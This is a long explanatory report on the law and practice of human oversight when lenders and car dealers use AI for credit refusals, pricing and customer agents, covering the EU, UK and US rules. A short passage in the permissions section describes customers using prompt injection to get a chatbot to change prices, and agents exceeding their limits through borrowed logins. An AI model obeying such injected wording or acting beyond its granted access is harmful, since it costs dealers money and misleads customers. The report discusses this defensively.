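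The second change matters more to lenders. On a strict reading of the present text, automation is hardly ever necessary for a loan, because an employee could decide instead. The 2018 guidelines are somewhat more lenient, since they accept that a very large number of applications can make human review impractical. A lender as large as Ally Financial could use that argument, unlike a dealer that finances 20 cars a week. The Commission's wording would have made the exception available to both.

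EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a conditional permission. Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have partly agreed. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. A later draft by the Council of the EU (2026), dated May, again included a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its explanatory text kept the Commission's point that, for contracts, a firm may automate a decision that a person could also have made. The prohibition would formally remain, but the exception that lenders most want would become easier to use.

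The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on a final text can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form, and a lender that relies on the proposal to automate refusals is taking a risk.

### The right to human intervention in consumer credit

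The revised Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves automated processing", in the words of the European Parliament's summary. The right is not limited to assessments that are "solely" automated, so a lender whose analyst reads every file must still honour it if a model contributed to the assessment.

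According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, the right to human intervention lets a borrower demand a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to state their view, and a review of both the assessment and the credit decision. The lender must tell borrowers about this right and may not use data from social networks in the assessment.

The directive covers most car finance for private buyers. It applies to consumer credit of up to €100,000, whether the buyer borrows from a bank or through a dealer. It also applies to a lease that obliges or allows the customer to buy the car, but not to one that requires the customer to return it. It does not protect people who finance a vehicle for their business.

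Because the borrower has to ask, this right creates much less work for lenders than reviewing every refusal would. If a lender refuses 10,000 applications a month and a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing them all would take about 3,300 hours. If 3% of those refused ask for a review, the work takes 100 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a month. But the right doesn't help wrongly refused buyers who don't ask, and a buyer who needs a car this week may go to another lender instead.

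Member states had to pass the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation*, a regulatory tracker, lists France and Slovakia as having fully transposed the directive, France in September 2025. Malta's financial regulator announced its revised rules on the day of the deadline, according to Chambers' *Malta's transposition of the Consumer Credit Directive II*. Ireland had not published its law when the law firm A&L Goodbody wrote its guide to the directive. A directive generally gives a person no rights against a private lender until national law puts it into effect, so in a country that is late, a buyer who is refused credit may have only Article 22 to rely on.

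### What the AI Act requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act regulates the tool as well as the decision. Its list of high-risk systems includes any AI system intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or produce their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud. The list also covers systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or are used in decisions about promotion or dismissal. It does not include software that prices used cars.

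A system normally stays in this class even if it only advises. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, but not any that profile people. The exempt systems include those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a later assessment. Profiling includes using personal data automatically to evaluate someone's economic situation or reliability, as a default estimate does. The model in the running example is therefore high-risk even if the analyst ignores it.

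Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Article 26 requires the deployer, the firm that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months in most cases, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. A finance company that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

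These articles do not require a person to approve each loan. A lender could let the model refuse applicants automatically while a trained employee watches for unusual patterns and can switch it off. That arrangement might satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules but would still need an exception under Article 22. Conversely, an analyst may study a file carefully enough to take the refusal outside Article 22, but the lender would still break the AI Act if it never trained the analyst to interpret the model.

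Lenders have time to prepare for the high-risk duties, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for credit assessment and employment systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*, from the leasing industry federation Leaseurope, gives the same date. The delay does not affect the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

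### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. That factor weighs against a lender whose analyst looks at little besides a credit score.

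More importantly, a British lender no longer needs one of the three narrow exceptions to automate a refusal, unless it uses sensitive data. It must give the applicant information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, describes the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* on the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

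A British lender with a good model therefore has less reason to pretend that a person decides. It can openly automate refusals and have experienced staff handle challenges. This may serve applicants better than having an analyst confirm hundreds of refusals a day.

The ICO explained its view of the new test in draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which it opened for consultation on 31 March. Under the draft, the rules apply if a system makes a significant decision about a person and no one is meaningfully involved. The ICO proposes a broad meaning for "decision", according to *Automated decision-making*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. This could bring outside score suppliers under the rules, as SCHUFA did in the EU. But British courts do not have to follow that 2023 CJEU judgment, so a British supplier has more room to argue that it only advises.

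The reviewer must also be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. An analyst who reopens a refusal after the dealer complains may provide a safeguard, but the original decision remains automated.

In March 2026 the ICO reported that the more than 30 employers it had contacted often relied on recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. The group is too small to show how common the problem is, and the ICO did not study car lenders. But the finding shows that an employer can believe a person is in charge when the software is making the selection. In a May draft assessing the guidance's likely effects,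 the ICO (2026) again cited inconsistent practice on human involvement.

### The running example under all the tests

Suppose the buyer applied for the equivalent of the $30,000 loan in the EU or Britain, and the finance company's own model again produced the 14% estimate. An analyst who confirms the refusal after 40 seconds without opening the file has added nothing to the decision. In the EU, the refusal is probably an automated decision, which the company may make only under one of the three exceptions. In Britain, it is probably automated too, but it is lawful if the company provides the safeguards.

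If the analyst has the authority to approve the loan and studies the file for 15 minutes after seeing the estimate, the decision counts as a person's under both Article 22 and the British test. Unlike Colorado's rules, neither law presumes that the estimate influenced the analyst, though a company should still keep records in case a regulator asks. An EU buyer may still demand an explanation and a review under the Consumer Credit Directive, because the assessment involved automated processing. The AI Act's duties will also apply from December 2027.

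| Law | What brings the refusal under it | Analyst confirms in 40 seconds | Analyst sees the estimate, then studies the file for 15 minutes | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Probably covered | Not covered, though a score from an outside supplier might be | May 2018 |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive | Automated processing in the creditworthiness assessment | Covered | Covered | 20 November 2026, through national law |
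| EU: AI Act | Use of an AI system intended to assess creditworthiness | Covered | Covered | 2 December 2027 |
| Britain: Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Probably covered | Not covered | 5 February 2026 |
| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189 | An output that materially influences a consequential decision | Covered | Probably not covered, if the company has records | 1 January 2027, with enforcement suspended |
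| California: ADMT rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Covered, if the data were not exempt | Not covered | 1 January 2027 |

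## Deciding what the AI may do and what needs a person's approval

An analyst can spend 15 minutes on a refusal only if the software holds it until the analyst has finished. Someone at the firm has to decide what each tool may do and change the software's settings to match, because a policy stating that people make the decisions does not delay the refusal.

The January 2026 white paper from STAR recommends that a dealership start with an "acceptable use matrix", a table showing which departments may use which kinds of AI, for what purposes, and where a person has to sign off. The paper also suggests stating in the dealership's AI policy that AI will "augment employee capabilities, not replace human decision-making in final outcomes without review".

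That sentence has a sensible aim, but a dealership could comply with it and still automate almost everything. It does not define a final outcome, so employees may disagree about whether leaving a lender off a list counts as one. It also lets software replace a person's decision as long as someone reviews the result, even after the decision takes effect. For example, a manager could meet the requirement by skimming the previous day's automatic price changes each morning.

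### From a list of tools to a set of permissions

The first step is to list every AI tool in use. Some won't appear in purchase records, because suppliers add AI features to software the dealership already owns and employees sign up for free chatbots. Checking which programs are connected to the customer and inventory systems, and asking each department what it uses, can turn up others.

Next, the firm lists the binding decisions that each tool can affect. A tool can affect a decision by writing to the record that settles the matter, by producing output that a person relies on, or by leaving something out, as when lender-matching software passes over a lender. The firm can ask what would happen to the customer if nobody looked at the output until tomorrow. If an email would go out anyway, for example, the tool is acting on its own, however the vendor describes it.

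The firm then gives each combination of tool and decision one of four levels of permission:

- Inform: the tool supplies facts, such as a car's mileage or a summary of an application, and proposes nothing.
- Recommend: the tool proposes a choice, and nothing happens until a person enters a decision.
- Act within fixed bounds: the tool carries out the decision itself, inside limits that a manager has set, and sends anything outside them to a person.
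- Never act: the tool takes no part in the decision and passes any question about it to an employee.

How much the AI may do without a person's approval depends on how much a mistake would harm the customer and how easily the firm could undo it. The firm can fix a mistaken test-drive booking with a phone call, but a buyer refused by mistake may lose the car and may never learn about the mistake.

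*Auto lenders spent on AI. Here's what paid off* (Rice, 2026) reports that a panel of vehicle-lending executives graded conversations with borrowers on a similar scale. The options were to automate the conversation, automate it with a person ready to take over, or leave it to a person. Recording a late borrower's promise to pay scored 4.5 out of 5, and welcoming a new borrower scored 4.4. The article is promotional, and the panel's criteria combined compliance exposure with how soon the investment would pay off. A firm setting permissions should consider the two separately, because a quick return does not make an error less harmful to the borrower.

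For each decision, the matrix also names the role that approves it and a stand-in for days off. The approver needs the power to decide. In one of STAR's training exercises, employees are asked how they would double-check an AI recommendation to deny a loan to a customer they think is qualified. In an indirect loan, dealership employees cannot approve the credit, but they can make sure the application reaches the finance company. STAR also proposes an "AI Lead" to coordinate the dealership's AI projects, which is a useful job, but that person cannot also judge every trade-in.

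Software permissions then have to enforce the matrix. STAR recommends least privilege, which means giving a tool's account access only to the data and functions it needs. In its example, a scheduling assistant can read the calendar but not the whole customer database. By the same principle, a tool that only recommends prices should be able to read the price field but not change it.

Removing a chatbot's write access to prices is a stronger safeguard than telling it not to change them, because it works whatever text the model produces. If a supplier gives the instruction but leaves the chatbot's account able to change prices, the limit lasts only as long as the model follows the instruction. A customer might find wording that gets around it. This is a form of attack known as prompt injection, which STAR advises dealers to assess.

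The same reasoning applies to human confirmation for AI agents. STAR advises that people confirm large orders and that agents defer to people whenever the agents are uncertain. Uncertainty is a poor trigger on its own because a model can be confidently wrong. A dollar limit also catches confident mistakes in large orders. The ordering system should keep an order that needs confirmation as a draft until an employee releases it from an account that the agent cannot use.

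The final step is to keep a log and test whether the tools stay within their limits. STAR recommends recording every action an agent takes, with its input and time, and raising an alert if, for example, the agent sends unusually many messages in an hour. To show that a person decided, the log also needs the employee's name, what the screen displayed, when the employee opened the file and what they chose. Before launch, the dealership can create a fictional customer and ask each tool to do everything the matrix forbids. STAR similarly suggests giving tools tricky or false information, and running them alongside employees for a while to compare results.

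STAR's paper leaves dealers to work out much of this procedure. It has no filled-in matrix and no levels of permission, does not say who should approve which decision, and does not mention adverse action notices. Its legal summary for Colorado covers only the 2024 law, which the state has since replaced. The paper says that truly agentic AI is "not a today issue" for most dealerships, although agents were already working on some dealers' websites in 2025.

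### What lenders have built

Large vehicle lenders commonly let software decide the easy applications and send the rest to people. In a 2015 prospectus, Toyota Motor Credit Corporation, the carmaker's US finance company, said its systems typically approved the strongest applications automatically. One system, carLOS, could also decline the weakest, using factors such as loan length, amount advanced, payment-to-income ratio and FICO credit score. Credit analysts decided the remaining applications and could approve ones the software had declined. Medici List's *Toyota Motor Credit Corp*, a machine-written summary of company filings, indicates that automatic approvals and denials continued into fiscal 2026.

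In the matrix's terms, Toyota's software acted within fixed bounds at both ends of the range. An analyst's power to reverse a refusal helps a buyer only if someone asks the analyst to use it. Bickart, general manager of the dealer software supplier OfferLogix, says a finance manager could once phone an underwriter and explain a borderline case. Bickart argues that with AI in control "there's no one to call", and wants underwriters and finance managers to have authority to step in. The article is an opinion piece without data, but Toyota's description shows that a lender can automate refusals and still have someone to call.

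In a 2018 prospectus, Toyota Motor Credit Corporation told investors that whether software or an analyst had accepted a contract was "not indicative" of the contract's quality. This is the company's own judgment, and it covers only accepted contracts, so it cannot show whether automatic refusals were right.

Ally Financial makes the strongest claims about keeping people involved in decisions. Besides its technology chief's remark about the "human factor", the company told the Responsible AI Institute in an interview that it prioritises human involvement in decision-making. But American Banker's *How Ally uses AI to approve auto loans* reported in 2021 that most loans dealers submitted were "approved in automated fashion", because the data was easy to verify. The article mainly describes Ally's contract-processing centres, so "approved" may refer to checking documents rather than deciding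 to lend.

Some loans needed further proof, such as proof of income after a job change, and employees used to handle these. Ally had begun using software from the supplier Informed.IQ to check such details against databases, with credit analysts handling the cases it could not confidently verify. Ally declined to give numbers. Informed.IQ's founder claimed the software was 99% accurate in calculating applicants' income under Ally's policies, which would mean 100 errors in every 10,000 calculations.

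The Informed.IQ case shows a weakness in sending only exceptions to people. If an exception is whatever the software cannot handle, people review fewer cases each time the software improves, even though no one decided to reduce human review. A lender can prevent this by defining exceptions by what is at stake, for example by sending every recommended refusal to an analyst. If Ally refused 29% of its applications, roughly the market average, reviewing each refusal for ten minutes would take fewer than 400 employees, compared with about 1,300 to read every file.

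Ally's use of AI for drafting offers better evidence of human review. Ally Financial says its employees reported that about 82% of AI-written call summaries needed no changes. They found something to change in the rest, which suggests that they were reading the summaries. The company says it also requires employees to complete training in risks and controls before using generative AI. A 2026 job advertisement on Mediabistro was for a director to turn Ally's AI policy into software tools and engineering patterns, including for AI agents. Many AI policies lack this enforcement step, though the advertisement does not show what Ally has built.

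Other lenders' descriptions leave the division of work less clear. GM Financial's *U.S. loan, lease & floorplan securitization platforms* (2026) lists 19 regional credit centres with underwriting teams, as well as custom scorecards that the company monitors every quarter. It does not give the share of applications that software decides, so it does not show whether a person decides each one. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, set a condition that GM Financial's new bank get written non-objection from the FDIC's regional director before deploying its credit decision engine. This makes a named official responsible for approving the system, but not individual loans.

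Suppliers have commercial reasons to favour automation. defi SOLUTIONS, which sells loan software, ranks lenders by speed, with "near-instant decisions" at the top, and recommends sending only "true exceptions" for review. By that measure, a lender looks worse each time an analyst reads a file. According to FICO's *Navigating Risk Management with Machine Learning*, Santander uses FICO's platform to approve or decline applicants, assign adverse action and estimate default risk for pricing. A lender using such a platform needs a separate row in its matrix for each of these decisions.

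There is still a good case for automating approvals. A Chase Auto executive told Harris that a lender does not want to slow the process down, especially for "people with great credit". These customers gain little from waiting. A wrong approval can leave a buyer with a loan they can't afford, but the lender shares that loss, so it has a reason to prevent it.

### What AI agents do for dealers and online sellers

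Capital One, a bank that also finances cars, has built an AI agent system called Chat Concierge for car dealers' websites. It compares cars, shows financing options, estimates trade-in values and books test drives through the dealer's customer system, according to Euromoney's *Prem Natarajan on Capital One’s AI stairway to heaven*. Natarajan, who heads the bank's enterprise AI work, told Fortune (2025) that the bank wanted to start at "the low end of the risk spectrum".

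Most of these functions fit that description, because comparing cars only gives shoppers information and a test drive is easy to cancel. The trade-in estimate carries more risk, since a shopper may take it for an offer. Capital One's *Driving the future of car buying with agentic AI* describes the bank's aim as transferring "the cognitive burden from the human to the system". That is convenient for shoppers, but those who let the assistant compare financing options will depend on which options it shows.

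TWIML AI's *How Capital One Delivers Multi-Agent Systems with Rashmi Shetty* (2026), the summary of a podcast interview, mentions handoffs to people and policies that apply while the agents run, separate from the agents' design. This separation is sound because a mistake in an agent's design then doesn't remove its limits. A count of forbidden actions attempted and blocked would be evidence that the limits work. VentureBeat reports an improvement of up to 55% in dealers' customer engagement, but that figure is about sales and doesn't show whether the limits work.

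The published results for Carvana, an online used-car seller, also concern efficiency. Finance Connect reports that the share of customers who dealt only with Carvana's AI service agent, Sebastian, nearly tripled in two years, and that calls per purchase fell by 20%. Customers may call less because Sebastian answers their questions well or because they have given up on reaching a person, and readers cannot tell from either figure what Sebastian is allowed to decide. Other suppliers leave the conversation to employees. *PromptPath uses AI to help dealers make phone calls (between actual humans)* (Overby, 2026) describes a new company whose AI assists with calls between dealership staff and customers.

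### A matrix for one dealership

A hypothetical dealership sells 17 cars a week and uses eight AI tools. Three of the tools appear twice in the dealership's matrix because each can reach two decisions that need different levels.

| Tool | Decision it can reach | Level | Who approves | Limit in the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website assistant | Booking a test drive | Act within fixed bounds | Sales manager, for requests outside opening hours | Can write only to open calendar slots |
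| Website assistant | Whether a shopper qualifies for credit | Never act | Finance manager, who sends the application to lenders | Has no credit data; passes the question to an employee |
| Used-car pricing tool | Advertised price | Act within fixed bounds | Used-car manager, outside the bounds | One change a day of up to $300, and never more than $1,000 from the manager's price |
| Used-car pricing tool | Sale price in the contract | Never act | Sales manager | Cannot open the deal file |
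| Trade-in appraisal tool | Offer for the customer's car | Recommend | Used-car manager | The offer stays blank until the manager types a figure |
| Lead-scoring tool | Which shoppers get a call | Recommend | Sales manager | Can sort leads but not hide or close them |
| Fraud-check tool | Whether an application goes to any lender | Recommend | Finance manager | Can flag an application but not discard it |
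| Lender-matching tool | Which lenders receive an application | Recommend | Finance manager | Shows every lender; cannot submit |
| Lender-matching tool | Contract rate | Never act | General manager | Cannot write to the rate field |
| Résumé tool | Who gets an interview | Inform | Hiring manager | Summarises without scoring; cannot reject anyone |
| General drafting assistant | Promises to customers about price, credit or warranty | Recommend | Employee who sends the message | Cannot send messages or open credit files |

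The pricing row needs both of its dollar limits. Suppose the used-car manager lists a car at $24,000 and the tool keeps cutting the price. It can go to $23,700, $23,400 and $23,100 on successive days, and on the fourth day it stops at $23,000 and sends the manager a request. With only the daily limit, the tool could take $9,000 off the price in 30 days without breaking a rule.

The résumé tool provides information but no recommendations because the dealership has chosen to avoid rankings, although the law may permit them. The general manager approves the rate because a finance manager's pay may depend on the markup.

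The dealership should also check that its managers have time for the approvals. If it handles 25 credit applications and 15 trade-ins a week, and managers spend five minutes on each list of lenders and ten on each trade-in, the approvals take about four and a half hours a week. Two managers can easily fit that in, so a dealership, unlike a large national lender, can have a person approve each of these decisions.

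### How the limits fail

A default setting can turn a recommendation into a decision. The supplier of the lender-matching tool might deliver it with the top lender already ticked and a timer that submits the application after ten minutes. If the finance manager is with another customer when the timer runs out, the application goes out without anyone's approval, even though the matrix lists the tool as "recommend". The dealership should switch off the timer and leave the choice blank. It should also count the applications submitted without an employee's entry and treat even one as a failure of the permission.

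A ranking can hide options even when a person makes the final choice. Suppose the dealership works with 12 lenders but the screen shows only the five most likely to approve. The manager chooses carefully among those five, and the buyer gets a contract rate of 8%, but a lender further down the ranking would have led to 7%. On the running example's loan of $30,000 over 72 months, the buyer pays about $1,050 more. An override cannot correct this, because the manager never sees the better option. The manager needs to see all 12 lenders and be able to sort them by cost to the buyer.

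Agents often get write access to the price or rate field for convenience. An employee in a hurry to connect an agent may give it a manager's login, along with all of the manager's permissions. The log then records the agent's changes under the manager's name, so nobody can later tell which decisions the manager made. STAR warns that a pricing tool may cut prices too far because it is optimising for sales volume. An agent with access to the rate field could similarly cut a loan's rate too far when a buyer asks for a lower monthly payment.

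Each agent needs its own account that a manager can switch off. The dealership also has to check what each agent can do through other software. For example, an agent that cannot change a price directly may be able to do so by sending a request to the pricing tool.

Employees may also use tools that nobody has approved, which STAR calls shadow AI. If a salesperson asks a personal chatbot what to offer for a trade-in, the matrix doesn't cover the tool and the dealership has no log of its use. STAR recommends blocking risky applications, providing approved tools that are easy to use, and letting employees submit new ones for review. Blocking alone may lead employees to use their personal phones instead. The review also has to be quick, because salespeople won't wait a month for approval when they have customers to serve.

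A supplier's update can change a tool's level without anyone at the dealership noticing. STAR suggests reviewing AI governance quarterly or twice a year. If an update in January turned automatic submission back on, this dealership would handle about 500 applications before a June review caught the change. Staff would catch it the same day if they repeated the test with the fictional customer after every update.

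## Approving or refusing credit

A finance company may let its model or an analyst decide on the $30,000 application in the running example. Either way, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars discrimination and gives the buyer a right to the reasons for a refusal. The company may give only the reasons that actually led to the refusal, so it has to know how the decision was made.

### The notice after a refusal

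The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the CFPB issues under ECOA. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the finance company must tell the buyer its decision within 30 days of receiving all the information it normally considers. If it refuses credit, it must give its specific principal reasons or tell the buyer how to request them. It can't merely cite internal standards or a score that fell short. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

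The reasons a company gives for refusing credit can be very short. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the buyer moved too recently. It must also disclose a reason such as "age of automobile", even if the buyer can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The buyer learns what counted against them, but not how much it counted or what would have changed the result. In Europe, the CJEU has encouraged explanations that include those details.

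The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) lets a lender obtain a credit report to decide on an application, and adds duties if the report contributed to a refusal. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and explain the buyer's rights to a free copy and to dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors explain the score rather than the refusal, so listing them does not satisfy ECOA. For example, high card balances may have lowered a buyer's score, while the lender refused because the loan was too large relative to the car's value.

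A lender may also offer less than the buyer wanted. If the finance company will lend $24,000 but not $30,000, it must send this counteroffer within 30 days. If the buyer has not accepted within 90 days, the company must send an adverse action notice. It does not need to send this second letter if it combined the counteroffer and the adverse action notice in the first, according to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve System's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*.

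A lender can refuse credit before anyone fills in a formal application. If the chatbot on a lender's website evaluates a shopper's details and says the lender won't approve a loan, the lender has denied an application and must give the shopper notice. Merely describing the available loans doesn't count as a denial. A lender that lets a chatbot discuss individual cases may therefore be refusing people without recording it.

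### When a dealer has tried several lenders

Suppose the dealer sends the application to five lenders. If one offers a loan and the buyer takes it, the other four don't have to send notices. If all five refuse, or the buyer turns down the only offer, every lender that refused must notify the buyer. Each can send its own notice, or a third party such as the dealer can send one for all of them. A joint notice must include each lender's name and address. It must also state each lender's reasons or the buyer's right to request them.

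A lender that relies on the dealer to send the notice is not liable for the dealer's mistakes if it gave the dealer accurate information on time and has reasonable procedures to prevent them. But the lender often can't tell whether the buyer signed with a competitor, so the simplest policy is to send its own notice after every refusal.

The dealer's own duties are less clear, because the dealer is the original creditor on a retail installment contract. Relaying five lenders' refusals is different from withholding an application. If the finance manager reads the buyer's credit report and decides not to contact any lender, only the dealer can explain what happened. The FCRA's notice duty covers any person who takes adverse action based on a credit report (CFPB, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03*, 2023), so the dealer probably owes the buyer a notice. The same is probably true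 if lender-matching software uses the report, finds no suitable lender and leaves the application unsent.

### Drawing reasons from a model

On a simple scorecard, each factor earns points, and a low total means a high estimated risk of default. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a refusal. The lender can compare the buyer's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Hypothetical points for three factors show that the choice matters:

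| Factor | Buyer | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments relative to income | 22 | 41 (19 short) | 38 (16 short) |
| Loan amount relative to the car's value | 30 | 42 (12 short) | 50 (20 short) |
| Time in current job | 25 | 32 (7 short) | 33 (8 short) |

The buyer's debts come first on the list of reasons under one method, and the size of the loan comes first under the other. With 20 factors, the choice of method could remove a reason from the list. The comparison with applicants who barely passed is more useful to the buyer because it shows where the buyer fell short of approval.

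A machine-learning model may not assign each factor a fixed number of points to compare, since the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose a comparison applicant pays $350 a month on debts, wants a smaller loan than the buyer, and has an estimated default risk of 10%. Raising only the debt payments to the buyer's $600 increases the estimate to 11.5%. Raising only the loan to the buyer's amount increases it to 11%. Raising both increases it to 14%, the buyer's estimated risk.

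The debts' share of this four-point increase depends on the order of the changes. If the debts change first, they account for 1.5 points and the loan for 2.5. If the loan changes first, it accounts for 1 point and the debts for 3. A common method, Shapley values, averages the shares over every possible order, which gives 2.25 points to the debts and 1.75 to the loan. Twenty factors have more than two quintillion possible orders, so software estimates the average.

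The software's answer still depends on which applicant is used for comparison, and when two factors rise and fall together, the software may attribute the result to either one. Regulation B accepts any method that produces results substantially similar to those of the two methods in its commentary. A lender with a complex model should therefore test whether its method meets that standard before including the results in letters.

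The lender must then state the factor accurately. The CFPB's 2023 circular gave the example of an algorithm that denies someone credit because of their profession. A letter citing "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted income. Lenders can name the actual factor because Regulation B does not limit them to the reasons on its sample forms.

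### When the analyst has other reasons

When an analyst helps decide a credit application, the model's reasons may not be the true reasons for a refusal. If the software refuses an application on its score alone, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If the application passes the model but an analyst refuses it, the reasons must come from what the analyst reviewed, even if the model used some of the same factors. If the score falls in a "gray band" that doesn't decide the application, and an analyst refuses it after reviewing the file, the reasons must come from both the scored factors and the analyst's review.

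The commentary does not describe the arrangement in the running example, where the model recommends refusal and the system waits for an analyst. The gray band is the closest match, because the score alone does not decide the application. An analyst who weighed both the 14% estimate and the file should give reasons from both. If the analyst recorded a refusal before seeing the estimate, the model's factors did not affect the decision, and the letter should omit them.

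Refusal letters can easily give the wrong reasons if the software always prints the model's top factors. If analysts refuse 1,000 applications a month, 150 of them on grounds of their own, those 150 letters may be false even though every refusal was defensible. The system should require analysts to enter their reasons before it drafts the letter. A menu of reasons is not enough if an analyst who simply followed the score can pick whichever sounds plausible.

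### A defective notice and a sound one

Suppose the buyer lives in Colorado and completes the application on 3 March 2027. The model's estimate rests mainly on the buyer's debts and the size of the loan relative to the car's value. An analyst sees the estimate, studies the file for 15 minutes and finds that rent, existing debts and the new loan would take 79% of the buyer's income. The analyst refuses on 19 March, relying on both. A defective notice might read:

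> Thank you for applying for vehicle financing. We regret that we cannot approve your request. Our automated system weighs many factors, and your application did not reach the required score. The reason is that your income is insufficient for the amount of credit you requested.

Missing a required score is not a specific reason. The line about income comes from the CFPB's sample form and sounds specific, but the company refused because of how much of the buyer's income was already committed. A buyer who believed the letter might look for overtime instead of paying off a debt that costs $250 a month. The letter also omits the analyst's part in the decision and everything the FCRA requires. A sound notice might read:

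> We cannot approve your application, received through Hill Road Motors, for a 72-month loan of $30,000. Our principal reasons are that your rent, existing debt payments and the payment on this loan would be too high relative to your income, and that the loan is too large relative to the value of the vehicle. We used a credit report from Example Credit Bureau, whose address and toll-free telephone number are below. The bureau did not make this decision and cannot explain it. Within 60 days you can ask it for a free copy of your report, and you can dispute anything in the report that is incomplete or wrong. Your credit score on 3 March was 612, on a scale from 300 to 850, lowered mainly by high card balances and a short credit history. Before refusing the application, an analyst considered your file and a statistical model's estimate of the risk that you would not repay this loan. You can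 call 555-0100 to learn which model and data we used, to correct your data, or to ask for a person to review the decision again.

The company would add its name and address and the standard statement of the buyer's rights under ECOA, which identifies the federal agency that enforces the Act against that lender.

The last paragraph of the letter adds information that Colorado requires and an ordinary federal notice mostly omits. Under Colorado law, creditors can skip a separate state notice only if the federal notice includes this information. The notice must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also tell the buyer how to request corrections and human review, and how to find out the tool's name, version and developer and the kinds and sources of data it used.

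The deadlines differ too. Colorado allows 30 days from the decision, which would be 18 April, but the federal period began when the application was complete and ends on 2 April. A combined letter has to meet the earlier date. Regulation B requires the company to keep the application records for 25 months, while Colorado requires it to keep compliance records for three years.

The buyer's right to correct data covers facts but not predictions or scores. If the buyer showed that the $600 in monthly debts is really $350, someone with authority to change the decision would have to reconsider it using the primary evidence, where that is commercially reasonable.

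Before arguing that its model had no material influence on a refusal, a lender should check the letter it sent the buyer. If the letter lists the model's factors as principal reasons, the lender has already told the buyer in writing that the model influenced the decision.

### Federal policy on AI and refusals

Two CFPB circulars dealt directly with refusals by AI. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. The 2023 circular added that a lender can't tick the nearest reason on the sample form if it is not the real one. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven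 Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

The duty to give accurate reasons has not changed. The circulars stated policy and created no legal obligations, and the rule against ticking the closest available reason comes from the commentary to Regulation B. State attorneys general can still enforce ECOA, and applicants can still sue. Lenders have lost some useful examples, such as the one about professions, and probably face less risk of federal enforcement.

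Bank regulators issue guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty or misused model. The 2026 version, SR 26-2, is addressed to banks, not to car dealers or to finance companies outside the banking system. Because it is supervisory guidance, it does not give refused applicants a right to be told why they were refused.

The CFPB has made a larger change to how discrimination law treats disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and has no legitimate justification. For example, a model that gives points for time in the current job might refuse 30% of women and 20% of men. Under the old rule, an applicant could challenge that factor without proving that the lender meant to discriminate. The doctrine is especially important for models because they have no intentions that an applicant could prove.

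In April 2026 the CFPB removed this "effects test" from Regulation B. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), argues that ECOA lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other discrimination statutes. The rule also acknowledges the best evidence against that view, a 1976 Senate report that invited courts and agencies to consider the effects of a creditor's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so a lender still may not use race in its model or choose a substitute for race to exclude people.

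The change took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that fair-housing groups and other plaintiffs sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them.

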